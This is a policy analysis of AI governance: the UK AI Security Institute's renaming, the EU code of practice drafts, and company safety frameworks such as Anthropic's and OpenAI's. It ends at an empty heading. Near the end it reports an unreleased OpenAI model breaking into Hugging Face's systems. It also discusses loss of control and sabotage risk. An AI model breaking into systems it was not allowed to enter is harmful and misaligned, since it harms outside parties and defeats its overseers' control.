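| Jobs, markets and overreliance on AI | Jobs mentioned as a concern, but not a testing priority | A strand on societal resilience | Added |

### A loss against one baseline and not against another

Compared with the 2023 remit, the change is a real loss. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, took this view at the time. In a comment carried by UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, it called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable" but was deeply concerned that the government had cut bias from the scope. It warned that harms the government had promised to tackle might go unaddressed. The fact-checking charity Full Fact also objected.

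Kyle answered that the work on bias continued elsewhere. His department ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of dealing with bias and discrimination, and had a programme on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI responsibly. This is a fair reply if the purpose was only to have some part of government work on bias.

Kyle's assurance is a weaker reply if the purpose was independent testing of the most advanced models. The institute has access to leading models before their release and a large technical staff to examine them. A programme that funds remedies for bias doesn't do that testing. The assurance also depended on a department that Burnham abolished in July 2026, dividing its responsibilities (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Someone who wants to know whether the government still works on bias in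 AI now has to look in several places.

Someone concerned mainly with catastrophe would choose a narrower baseline, such as the one the same government set for the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Its *AI Safety Summit introduction* said the summit would concentrate on misuse and loss of control, but added that the government did not mean to minimise wider harms to society. Against this baseline, most of the substance survived the renaming and the part on loss of control grew. Dropping bias does not count as a loss, because the baseline never included it.

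So critics and defenders of the renaming can agree on every row of the table and still reach opposite verdicts, because they disagree about what a state institute for AI should be for. But using the summit as the baseline doesn't make Kyle's claim that the work would not change correct, because he was speaking about the institute, whose founding remit included bias.

In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, also saw the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence, where weaknesses in the models could endanger national security. The announcement describes the partnership more narrowly, as a way to assess risks, and the 2023 paper had already argued that only governments can run tests that need very sensitive knowledge.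 Still, closer ties with defence may mean that outsiders see less of what the institute finds, which would be a loss even if every research team stayed in place.

### The government's reasons and the case for political cover

Kyle told Parliament that the new name better described the institute's real job. In a letter to a Commons committee the same day, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched what the public expects of such a body, but did not say how he knew this. He also pointed to a clear rise over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. The government had an underlying economic reason as well, since it wanted people to trust AI enough to use it and expected growth to follow.

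The first reason is partly right. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said its focus had been on security from the start, and misuse was prominent in the 2023 remit. But "security" describes the alignment team less well than "safety" did.

The government may also have changed the name to protect the institute's work. By early 2025 "AI safety" had become a political liability, especially in Washington. At the Paris AI summit, three days before Kyle spoke in Munich, the American vice-president JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Some American politicians associated "safety" with censorship. The institute needed the cooperation of American companies and officials, so it had good reason to choose a word they liked and to say publicly that it did not police speech.

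Some of the evidence fits this account. In the statement to Parliament that announced the new name, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and said the institute would be critical to dealing with them. He would probably not have written this if he had wanted to end that work. Research on alignment and control continued, and the budget grew. The institute survived the abolition of its department and is now part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

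Political protection is a plausible motive for the new name, but it remains a guess, and none of this shows that the name made the difference. The institute had already survived a change of government under its old name, when Labour replaced the Conservatives who founded it in July 2024. AI also became much more capable after February 2025, which might have persuaded ministers to fund the institute under either name. No minister has publicly given political protection as a reason, though a minister with that motive would have had good reason not to say so.

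British officials did not avoid the word "safety" for long, even if it was a liability. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) refers to the country's leadership on "AI safety and security". The institute's research grants also mix the two ideas. The UK government opened a £5 million fund for work on "AI security threats", and its examples were preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure, which can happen without an attacker.

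A name may also have slow effects that these records don't show. A specialist in discrimination is less likely to apply for a job at a security institute, so over ten years the staff could shift toward security specialists. Officials elsewhere may stop sending the institute questions about fairness.

### The American institute and the international network

The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The new name drops "safety" but, unlike the UK institute's, does not add "security". The center stayed within the national standards agency and remained responsible for making voluntary testing agreements with AI companies.

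The centre's remit changed along with its name. The Commerce Department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also told the centre to assess AI systems from rival countries and to resist foreign rules that the department considered burdensome for American companies. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the changes as a break with the past, whereas Kyle had promised continuity. On the announced remit alone, the American change goes further than the British one, because the list of risks leaves out loss of control, which matters even on the narrow baseline of catastrophic risk. However, a remit is only one of the five records, and "such as" leaves the centre room to study other dangers.

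In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which linked the bodies of nine countries and the European Union, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as its coordinator. The new name describes a method rather than a goal. It suits the members' joint work, which was mostly running tests and comparing ways of testing. It also suits a group in which two founding members had themselves dropped the word "safety". But measurement can serve any purpose, so the members could measure models' capabilities well without ever asking whether the models are safe enough to release.

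## What the EU code of practice lost and kept between drafts

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to decide, before releasing a model, whether its risks are acceptable. The code's drafters published three drafts before the final text of July 2025, so anyone can follow a requirement from one version to the next. Some safeguards became stronger, but the Ada Lovelace Institute was right about others when it objected that the third draft's safeguards had been "considerably diluted from the first draft". Some of the losses look different if the final code is compared with the AI Act instead of the first draft.

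### Dilution and changes that look like it

One way to test for dilution, the weakening of requirements between a baseline and the adopted text, is to ask whether somebody could comply with the later text while doing less than the earlier one required. Suppose a city drafts a rule that landlords must test smoke alarms every month and post the results on the city's website. The council could change the draft in several ways before adopting it:

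- Dilution: landlords have to test the alarms only twice a year.
- Clarification: the council adds that pressing the test button counts as a test.
- Simplification: the council deletes a paragraph that repeated the duty in other words.
- Legal correction: the council drops the website because national law lets it regulate alarms but not publish information about private homes.

A legal correction also lets landlords do less. A tenant who compares the two drafts will therefore see a loss, even though the council never had the power to require publication. This gives opponents of a rule a reason to call any weakening a legal correction, and the only way to check is to read the statute. A supposed clarification can also be a dilution, for instance if the council says that looking at an alarm counts as testing it.

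One change to the code's cybersecurity rules was a real clarification. The second draft required companies to protect their models "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark", a security level defined by the research organisation RAND. The final code no longer names the benchmark and instead describes the attackers companies must protect against. They include insiders, and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These are much the same attackers as in SL3, so anyone who searched the final text only for the benchmark's name would mistakenly record a loss.

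### The code's place under the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced models, those "with systemic risk", to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the authorities, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the code provides it. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance, though it is not conclusive evidence. Companies that don't sign still have the same legal duties and must show compliance in another way.

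The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Nine of them were responsible for the safety and security chapter. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, a lead author of the 2023 white paper that defined frontier AI by its dangers. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

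The comparison below uses four texts:

- November 2024: the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024)
- December 2024: the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024)
- March 2025: the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)
- July 2025: the final safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*

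The middle columns of the table compare each version with the one before it, and the last column compares the final code with the November draft.

| Requirement | December | March | July | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Weaker before release, stronger after it | Stronger | Somewhat weaker | Stronger |
| Conditions for halting a model | Stronger | Mixed | Stronger | Stronger |
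| List of systemic risks | Mostly unchanged | Weaker | Somewhat stronger | Weaker |
| Public disclosure | Somewhat weaker | Weaker | Mostly unchanged | Weaker |
| Whistleblower protection | Stronger | Weaker | Weaker, and moved | Weaker |
| Performance indicators | Stronger | Weaker (removed) | Unchanged | Planned, then dropped |

### Outside testing and the decision to release

The November draft committed companies to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". It did not define "sufficient", and the general commitment applied only "as appropriate", so a company could have argued that a particular model needed little or no outside testing.

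The December draft was more precise but covered fewer cases. A company needed outside assessors for a given risk only if it couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. The March draft made outside assessment the default, requiring companies to obtain it before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe".

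The final code keeps this default and allows two exceptions. One lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The reference can be one of the company's own earlier models. If that model was on the market before the code came out, it need not have gone through the code's risk assessment, as long as there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

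The other exception covers a company that looks for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. It must have started early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This is reasonable in a young field with few evaluators, but a company might also find nobody because it offers unattractive terms.

The March draft called for outside "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", but the final July code requires only the evaluations. An outside evaluator might therefore test how well a model can hack without having to judge the company's reasons for releasing it. The final requirement is still stronger overall than the November draft, in which a wider review was only a possibility.

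Outsiders also have firmer rights after release. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Companies may not take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

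The rule on halting a model changed from a duty to write a policy into a duty to act. The November draft required companies to describe when they would not proceed with a model and how they might then proceed anyway, with "the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis" as one permitted route. The December draft removed that route. The March draft only required companies to compare risks with their own criteria "to inform the decision" about proceeding. The final code is much firmer, because signatories "will only proceed" if they determine that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must reduce the risks and reassess them before proceeding, and where necessary hold back, withdraw or recall the model.

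However, each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. The December draft wanted companies to define their risk levels, where possible, on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The final code requires companies to make their levels measurable and justify them, but the levels don't have to match those of other companies. If two companies had models that were equally good at helping amateurs carry out cyberattacks, one could release its model and the other could hold its model back, and both could be following the code.

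The regulator also sees the company's reasons later than the drafters first intended. Under the November draft, companies would send their risk reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "ahead of the decisions they pertain to". Under the final code, the report is due by the day the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days later if it supplies a shorter one in the meantime. The rule for release became stricter, but the AI Office may have less chance to object before the public can use the model.

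### Discrimination, publication and whistleblowers

The November draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and "large-scale illegal discrimination". The December draft folded automated AI research into loss of control, where it remains.

Discrimination stayed on the compulsory list in December. In March, as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* pointed out, the drafters moved it to an optional list along with other risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy. Only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation remained on the compulsory list.

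The final code partly reverses this. The same four risks are compulsory for every signatory, but companies must also compile a list of other risks that could be systemic. ALLAI (2025), in an analysis of the final text, notes that this process includes risks to fundamental rights. The code's own examples include non-discrimination and privacy. The company then decides which risks on its list are systemic, and one condition is that the risk be "specific to high-impact capabilities". Companies therefore have to consider discrimination, but they can drop it if they conclude that it doesn't qualify.

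The commitment to publish weakened with almost every version. Under the code, companies write two main documents, a framework that sets out their general policy for managing severe risks and a report on each model. The November draft committed companies to publishing both, apart from passages that would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The December draft let companies replace the model reports with "similar documents", such as the shorter descriptions they already published with their models.

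From the March draft on, companies had to publish only where needed to assess and reduce systemic risks. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that this makes secrecy the default. The final wording is "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and even then the company may publish a summary instead. In practice, the company will usually be the first to judge what is necessary. The AI Office still receives both documents in full, except anything national security laws require a company to remove.

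The November draft had a short commitment to "implement whistleblowing channels and afford appropriate whistleblowing protections". The December draft added details from the EU's whistleblower directive, such as requirements that companies acknowledge a report within seven days and respond to it within three months. In March the drafters reduced this to a promise not to retaliate against workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks, and to tell staff once a year about any AI Office mailbox for such reports.

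The final code no longer has a separate commitment on whistleblowing. It lists non-retaliation among "examples of indicators of a healthy risk culture", next to items such as staff surveys. Signatories must promote a healthy risk culture, but the items are joined by "and/or", so a company could argue that it meets the commitment in other ways. It would still have to obey the EU whistleblower directive, which the AI Act applies to reports of breaches of the Act.

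In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters named whistleblower protection as a remaining legal gap and recommended a dedicated, anonymous channel at the AI Office, which opened one in November 2025. Such a channel helps people report, but it doesn't replace a company's promise not to punish them.

### The missing performance indicators

The drafters had planned to attach performance indicators to the code's measures, and the December draft contained dozens. They dropped all of them in March, saying they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead.

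Some of the cuts simplified the code. One indicator in the December draft was the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. The measure already required companies to define such a level for every risk, so the indicator added a way of counting but no new duty.

Other indicators did add something. One would have given outside evaluators access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. The final code requires "adequate free access" but sets no deadline, so a slow company is harder to fault. Another would have let evaluators publish their findings after a 60-day notice period. The main text kept that idea with a period of 30 business days, which favours evaluators because it is only about six weeks.

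The final code also sets precise deadlines for reporting incidents, where the December draft asked for reports "without undue delay". Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. So although dropping the indicators made some duties harder to check, the code still has numerical requirements.

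### Who asked for the changes

The December draft is unusually informative about lobbying, because the drafters explained many of their changes in boxes beneath the text. AI companies had told them that there were still few qualified outside assessors and that compulsory assessment might become a "de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants wanted stricter testing. The drafters responded by specifying when a company needed outside assessment and clarifying that it could disagree with an assessor's recommendations.

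Companies also complained that publishing model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act, and the drafters cite these complaints as their reason for relaxing the requirement. This is good evidence that industry influenced that clause.

The drafters accepted another objection for a reason more closely related to safety. The November draft required companies to send the AI Office the same report they used for their own decisions. Some respondents called this onerous and warned that it could harm internal decision-making. The drafters feared that legal departments would insist on approving research into systemic risks before it began. They removed the rule and asked companies to include their reasoning in the report. If legal departments would have done this, the weaker rule may produce more honest research. But the AI Office lost a simple protection against receiving a more flattering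 report than the one managers had read.

Companies did not get everything they wanted. The final code rejects two requests made in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register that argues from the model providers' side. The paper called for outside assessment to be optional. It also called for harmful manipulation to be taken off the compulsory list, on the grounds that manipulation depends mostly on how somebody builds a product around a model.

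Civil society groups focused on fundamental rights. In March, the drafters had justified the optional list by saying that such risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT answered that those laws leave gaps. For example, the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many of the AI Act's protections apply to finished products, not to the models inside them. A joint letter published by CDT (2025) added that making these risks optional to consider would weaken outside assessment, because assessors would look only at the risks a company had identified.

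Some outside readers did not see the March draft as a retreat. Commentators at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, wrote in *EU AI Act* that many of the changes to the rules on systemic risk were going in a positive direction. They particularly liked the greater transparency about how companies decide to release a model.

Companies may have had better access to the drafters. All participants could comment in writing, but AI companies also had dedicated workshops with the chairs from early on. When the March draft came out, with only one round of drafting left, the European Commission announced that the chairs planned additional workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, published an investigation that drew on lobbying papers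 and interviews with participants. They concluded that large technology companies had used privileged access to weaken the code.

That method can show who met whom and what they asked for, but not that a clause would have been stronger without the meetings. The people interviewed also had a stake in the result. The drafters' explanations are better evidence about individual clauses, though they may leave out pressure the drafters preferred not to mention.

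### Choosing the text to compare with

The November draft is a natural baseline because it came first, but its drafters called it "light in detail" and warned that they might add, remove or modify measures. Drafters who expect objections may also ask for more than they hope to get. There is no evidence that the code's drafters did this, but if they did, losing part of the first draft would have been planned rather than a defeat.

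The provisions on whistleblower protection and performance indicators were strongest in the December draft, so comparing the final code with that draft instead of November's shows larger losses. Compared with the March draft, however, the final code improved in some respects, including its treatment of fundamental rights.

Whether the publication clause was diluted depends on the baseline. The final clause is weaker than the November draft's, because a company can now keep documents private that it would have had to publish. But it still imposes a limited duty that the Act does not, since none of the four duties in Article 55 requires companies to publish their risk assessments. The companies' complaint that publication went beyond the Act was therefore correct.

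The drafters didn't necessarily have to give way, because a voluntary code can contain promises that the law doesn't require, and this one does. According to the lobbying paper, the preamble to the Act lets companies choose internal or external testing as appropriate, yet the final code makes external evaluation the default. In practice, the drafters are limited by companies' freedom not to sign. If a code requires much more than the law does, companies may prefer to prove their compliance in some other way, and then the additional promises don't bind them.

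On discrimination, the two sides disagree about what the Act requires. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On a strict reading of "specific", discrimination may not qualify, because much weaker systems also discriminate. Moving it off the compulsory list was, on that reading, a legal correction.

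But the same definition includes negative effects on fundamental rights, and the preamble mentions harmful bias. CDT argues that a model's reach matters too, because one biased model can affect many products. It also cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that pattern is general, some discrimination does grow with a model's capabilities. One line of research on one dialect can't establish this, but it makes a blanket exclusion hard to defend. The final code requires companies to examine the question for each model, which fits the definition better than the March draft did, though it relies on companies to answer honestly.

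A similar process had earlier shaped the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which an expert group appointed by the Commission published in 2019. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had helped draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Metzinger reported that the group, under pressure from industry representatives and other members, dropped the phrase and some of the red lines, and renamed the rest "critical concerns".

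This is one participant's account, but a red line is clearly stronger than a concern, since a government can be concerned about something and still permit it. The AI Act of 2024 prohibits some forms of social scoring, so one of the red lines returned in binding law a little over five years after the guidelines. Weapons remained outside the Act because it doesn't cover military uses. A requirement that drafters remove from one text may return in another, and a comparison that stops at the adopted version will miss this.

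### Signatures and enforcement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in summer 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Most of the leading Western developers therefore accepted compulsory outside evaluation, which the lobbying paper had proposed making optional.

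The legal duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Act lets the Commission enforce them with fines only from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also said that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith.

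As of December 2026, the Commission has had its powers for only four months, too little time to judge the code by its enforcement. The drafters had warned that the AI Office needed far more staff, and recommended 100 people for its safety unit alone. They expected the systemic-risk rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies, but thought hundreds of models might soon exceed the Act's computing-power threshold unless the Commission updated it.

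Outsiders will have trouble judging whether companies keep their promises. The full reports on each model go to the AI Office, and the public may see a summary or nothing. The drafters weakened the publication clause, which would have made it easier to check how companies carry out the rest of the code.

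## Adoption on paper and in practice in company safety frameworks

A company can adopt a good safety policy and then ignore it. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this kind of gap, known as decoupling, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations set up plans, departments and procedures partly because outsiders expect respectable organisations to have them. Some of these get in the way of daily work, so managers keep them separate from that work and discourage close inspection. For example, the invented town of Ashford would be decoupled if its council voted for the living wage but its payroll office kept paying the old rate.

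In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) describe a similar pattern in poor countries' governments. They use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for an organisation copying the outward form of an institution that works elsewhere without its function. After violent unrest in the Solomon Islands in the early 2000s, for example, an international mission provided a modern courthouse and jail that cost millions of dollars. The courts used the new building twice in its first year. The jail had a handful of inmates, magistrates seldom visited, and a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

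Donors help sustain this. They find it easier to report money spent, training sessions held and reforms under way than improvements in justice, and they prefer a recognised "best practice" to an experiment that might embarrass them. An organisation that can win support through appearances has little reason to find out what works. Pritchett and colleagues discuss one possible remedy, in which donors pay only after a third party has verified an agreed result.

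The governments, customers and investors that AI companies answer to can easily check that a company has published a safety framework with a section on dangerous capabilities. But they can rarely see whether its staff tested a model properly, or whether anyone delayed a launch because of the results. Companies would therefore benefit from adopting a framework only on paper, though this doesn't prove that they do.

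Checking whether a company has adopted a safety idea in substance means comparing the original idea with the written framework, the framework with the company's conduct, and the conduct with its effect on risk. If a company follows a weak policy, its conduct isn't decoupled from the policy. A company may be safer than its rivals even if it breaks its own strict policy.

### The proposal of 2023

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) appeared a week after Anthropic's policy, which METR had helped to develop. A good policy, METR wrote, should have five components:

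- Limits: the dangerous capabilities that would make it unsafe to go further.
- Protections: the security and safeguards needed to contain the risk.
- Evaluation: tests that give early warning that a model is nearing a limit.
- Response: a pause in building more capable models if one passes a limit and the developer can't quickly improve its protections.
- Accountability: ways for others to verify that the developer keeps its commitments, criticise the policy and notice changes to it.

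By METR's reasoning, if a model could guide a terrorist through making a biological weapon and its developer couldn't reliably stop users from getting this help, the developer would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. If the developer couldn't keep thieves from copying the model, it would have to stop developing similar models until its security was good enough.

Safety frameworks were meant to keep protections ahead of capabilities, and a company's response to its test results is clearly essential to that. If the company will go ahead whatever the tests show, they can lower the risk only by changing somebody's mind.

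METR allowed an exception, in which a developer might continue if it thought other companies' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. METR also worried about a "lack of fidelity in communication" over what such a policy must do.

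Anthropic's first policy was stricter than this in one respect. Anthropic (2023) committed to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. It also committed to test after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and at least every three months, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It foresaw loosening the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state heading recklessly for global catastrophe. In a footnote, it added that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

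The accompanying announcement was a little softer, with Anthropic writing that its system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause. But in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, the company called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

### Twelve frameworks

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The original signatories were supposed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025.

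METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found twelve published policies in December 2025, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. At least eight of the twenty signatories had therefore not published a policy. The table shows which policies contained each component at that time, and some later changes.

| Component | Policies with it | Policies without it | Changes in 2026 |
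|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia | Google DeepMind added earlier thresholds; Anthropic replaced two with one |
| Timetable for tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI | Anthropic added regular reports on overall risk |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | |
| Safeguards on use | 12 | None | Anthropic kept its existing safeguards |
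| Security against theft of the model | 11 | Naver | Google DeepMind raised its standard; Anthropic made its next level a recommendation to the industry |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia | Anthropic limited its commitment to certain competitive situations |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI | Anthropic did the same here |
| Accountability | 12 | None | Anthropic added outside review in some cases |

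Every company promised some safeguards and some accountability, but only six had conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mimicry would produce this pattern, because appointing an oversight committee costs a company less than stopping a product. But the pattern could also have an innocent explanation, because METR's proposal was mainly for companies at the leading edge and suggested much simpler policies for the rest.

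The presence of a component doesn't show how strong it is. METR counted xAI among the companies with thresholds, but xAI's policy describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Meta's policy is firmer, saying the company "will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk.

OpenAI kept the link between tests and safeguards but softened it. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". These safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

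*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published at the time, argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the company didn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

Fortune (2025) reported a larger concession in the same revision. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing even a "critical" model if a rival had already released a similar one. This contrast somewhat overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. Still, the exception for rival releases does loosen the policy, and it allows the excuse that Anthropic's footnote had ruled out.

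By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced "tracked capability levels", which prompt an assessment before a model reaches a critical level, in an April 2026 addition to an earlier post. According to a summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

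Anthropic loosened its pause commitment in stages, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the exception to this commitment, in a footnote, from rogue actors to any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

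The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay its most capable models in only two situations:

- Anthropic has a clear lead. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
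- All the relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic will then delay until its own are at least as good.

If one close rival is careless, neither promise applies. METR's exception dealt with the same situation, and the new policy keeps some of its conditions. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks others already create, it must publish an analysis of the competition and of its own efforts to get governments to act. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report. So Anthropic kept much of the openness that METR wanted but turned the exception into the normal case. Williams and Freund describe the change as a move from strong safeguards that the company might lower to weaker ones that it might raise.

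Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. If it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. And no single company could provide some of the security it expected to need. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Doing so would have diluted the policy without changing its label, which would have been much harder for outsiders to spot.

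Williams and Freund add that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause. They first disliked the change but came to prefer it to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still expect it to make the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

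Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers considered Anthropic's commitments broken. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company had permanently bound itself. The defence is right that the policy allowed revision, since the first version already set out a procedure for changes. But outsiders can place little reliance on a promise that a company can withdraw before it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, and its new policy has no equivalent of their unconditional last resort.

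The new version is worse than the old one at keeping protections ahead of capabilities, which is METR's purpose for such policies. It is better at informing the public, because Anthropic now has to publish a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months, including some models it uses only internally. The company clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but any company can do that without a policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, keeps the same division between the company's own plans and its recommendations.

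### What the companies did

Most evidence of what companies do in practice comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's public record of its policy's history includes a review of the first year (Anthropic, 2026). The company had completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step, and in one field the tests weren't designed to provide the promised safety margin. Anthropic had also replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy, though it considered the policy ambiguous on this point.

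Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and a three-day delay is minor. The weak tests matter more, because a test that misses an ability can't trigger a safeguard. To close the gap between its policy and its conduct, Anthropic changed both. It began to track the missing techniques, but it also extended the interval between tests to six months and noted in the new policy that it couldn't yet predict the margin with confidence.

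In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. It did so as a precaution, without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold, which is strong evidence that the policy affected its conduct. In the same month it made what it called a minor revision to the security standard for that level, narrowing it so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

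A threshold for automated research had a similar history. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its latest model had not crossed this threshold, but said this was becoming harder to rule out. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage, which the old rule did not require for a model below the threshold. Two weeks later the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one.

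OpenAI provides the clearest example of a company stopping work. In August 2026 it found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached its Critical threshold for hacking. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Many projects involving Astra remained paused until they could meet stricter security requirements.

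This fits the framework, which required safeguards during development for a Critical model. It also placed a burden on OpenAI, which estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. But the break-in alone might have led to a pause, so we can't conclude from this episode that the framework caused it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold and described the safeguards for its release. Under this framework, then, reaching even the highest threshold delays a model's release and adds conditions but doesn't rule it out.

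### Whether the risk fell

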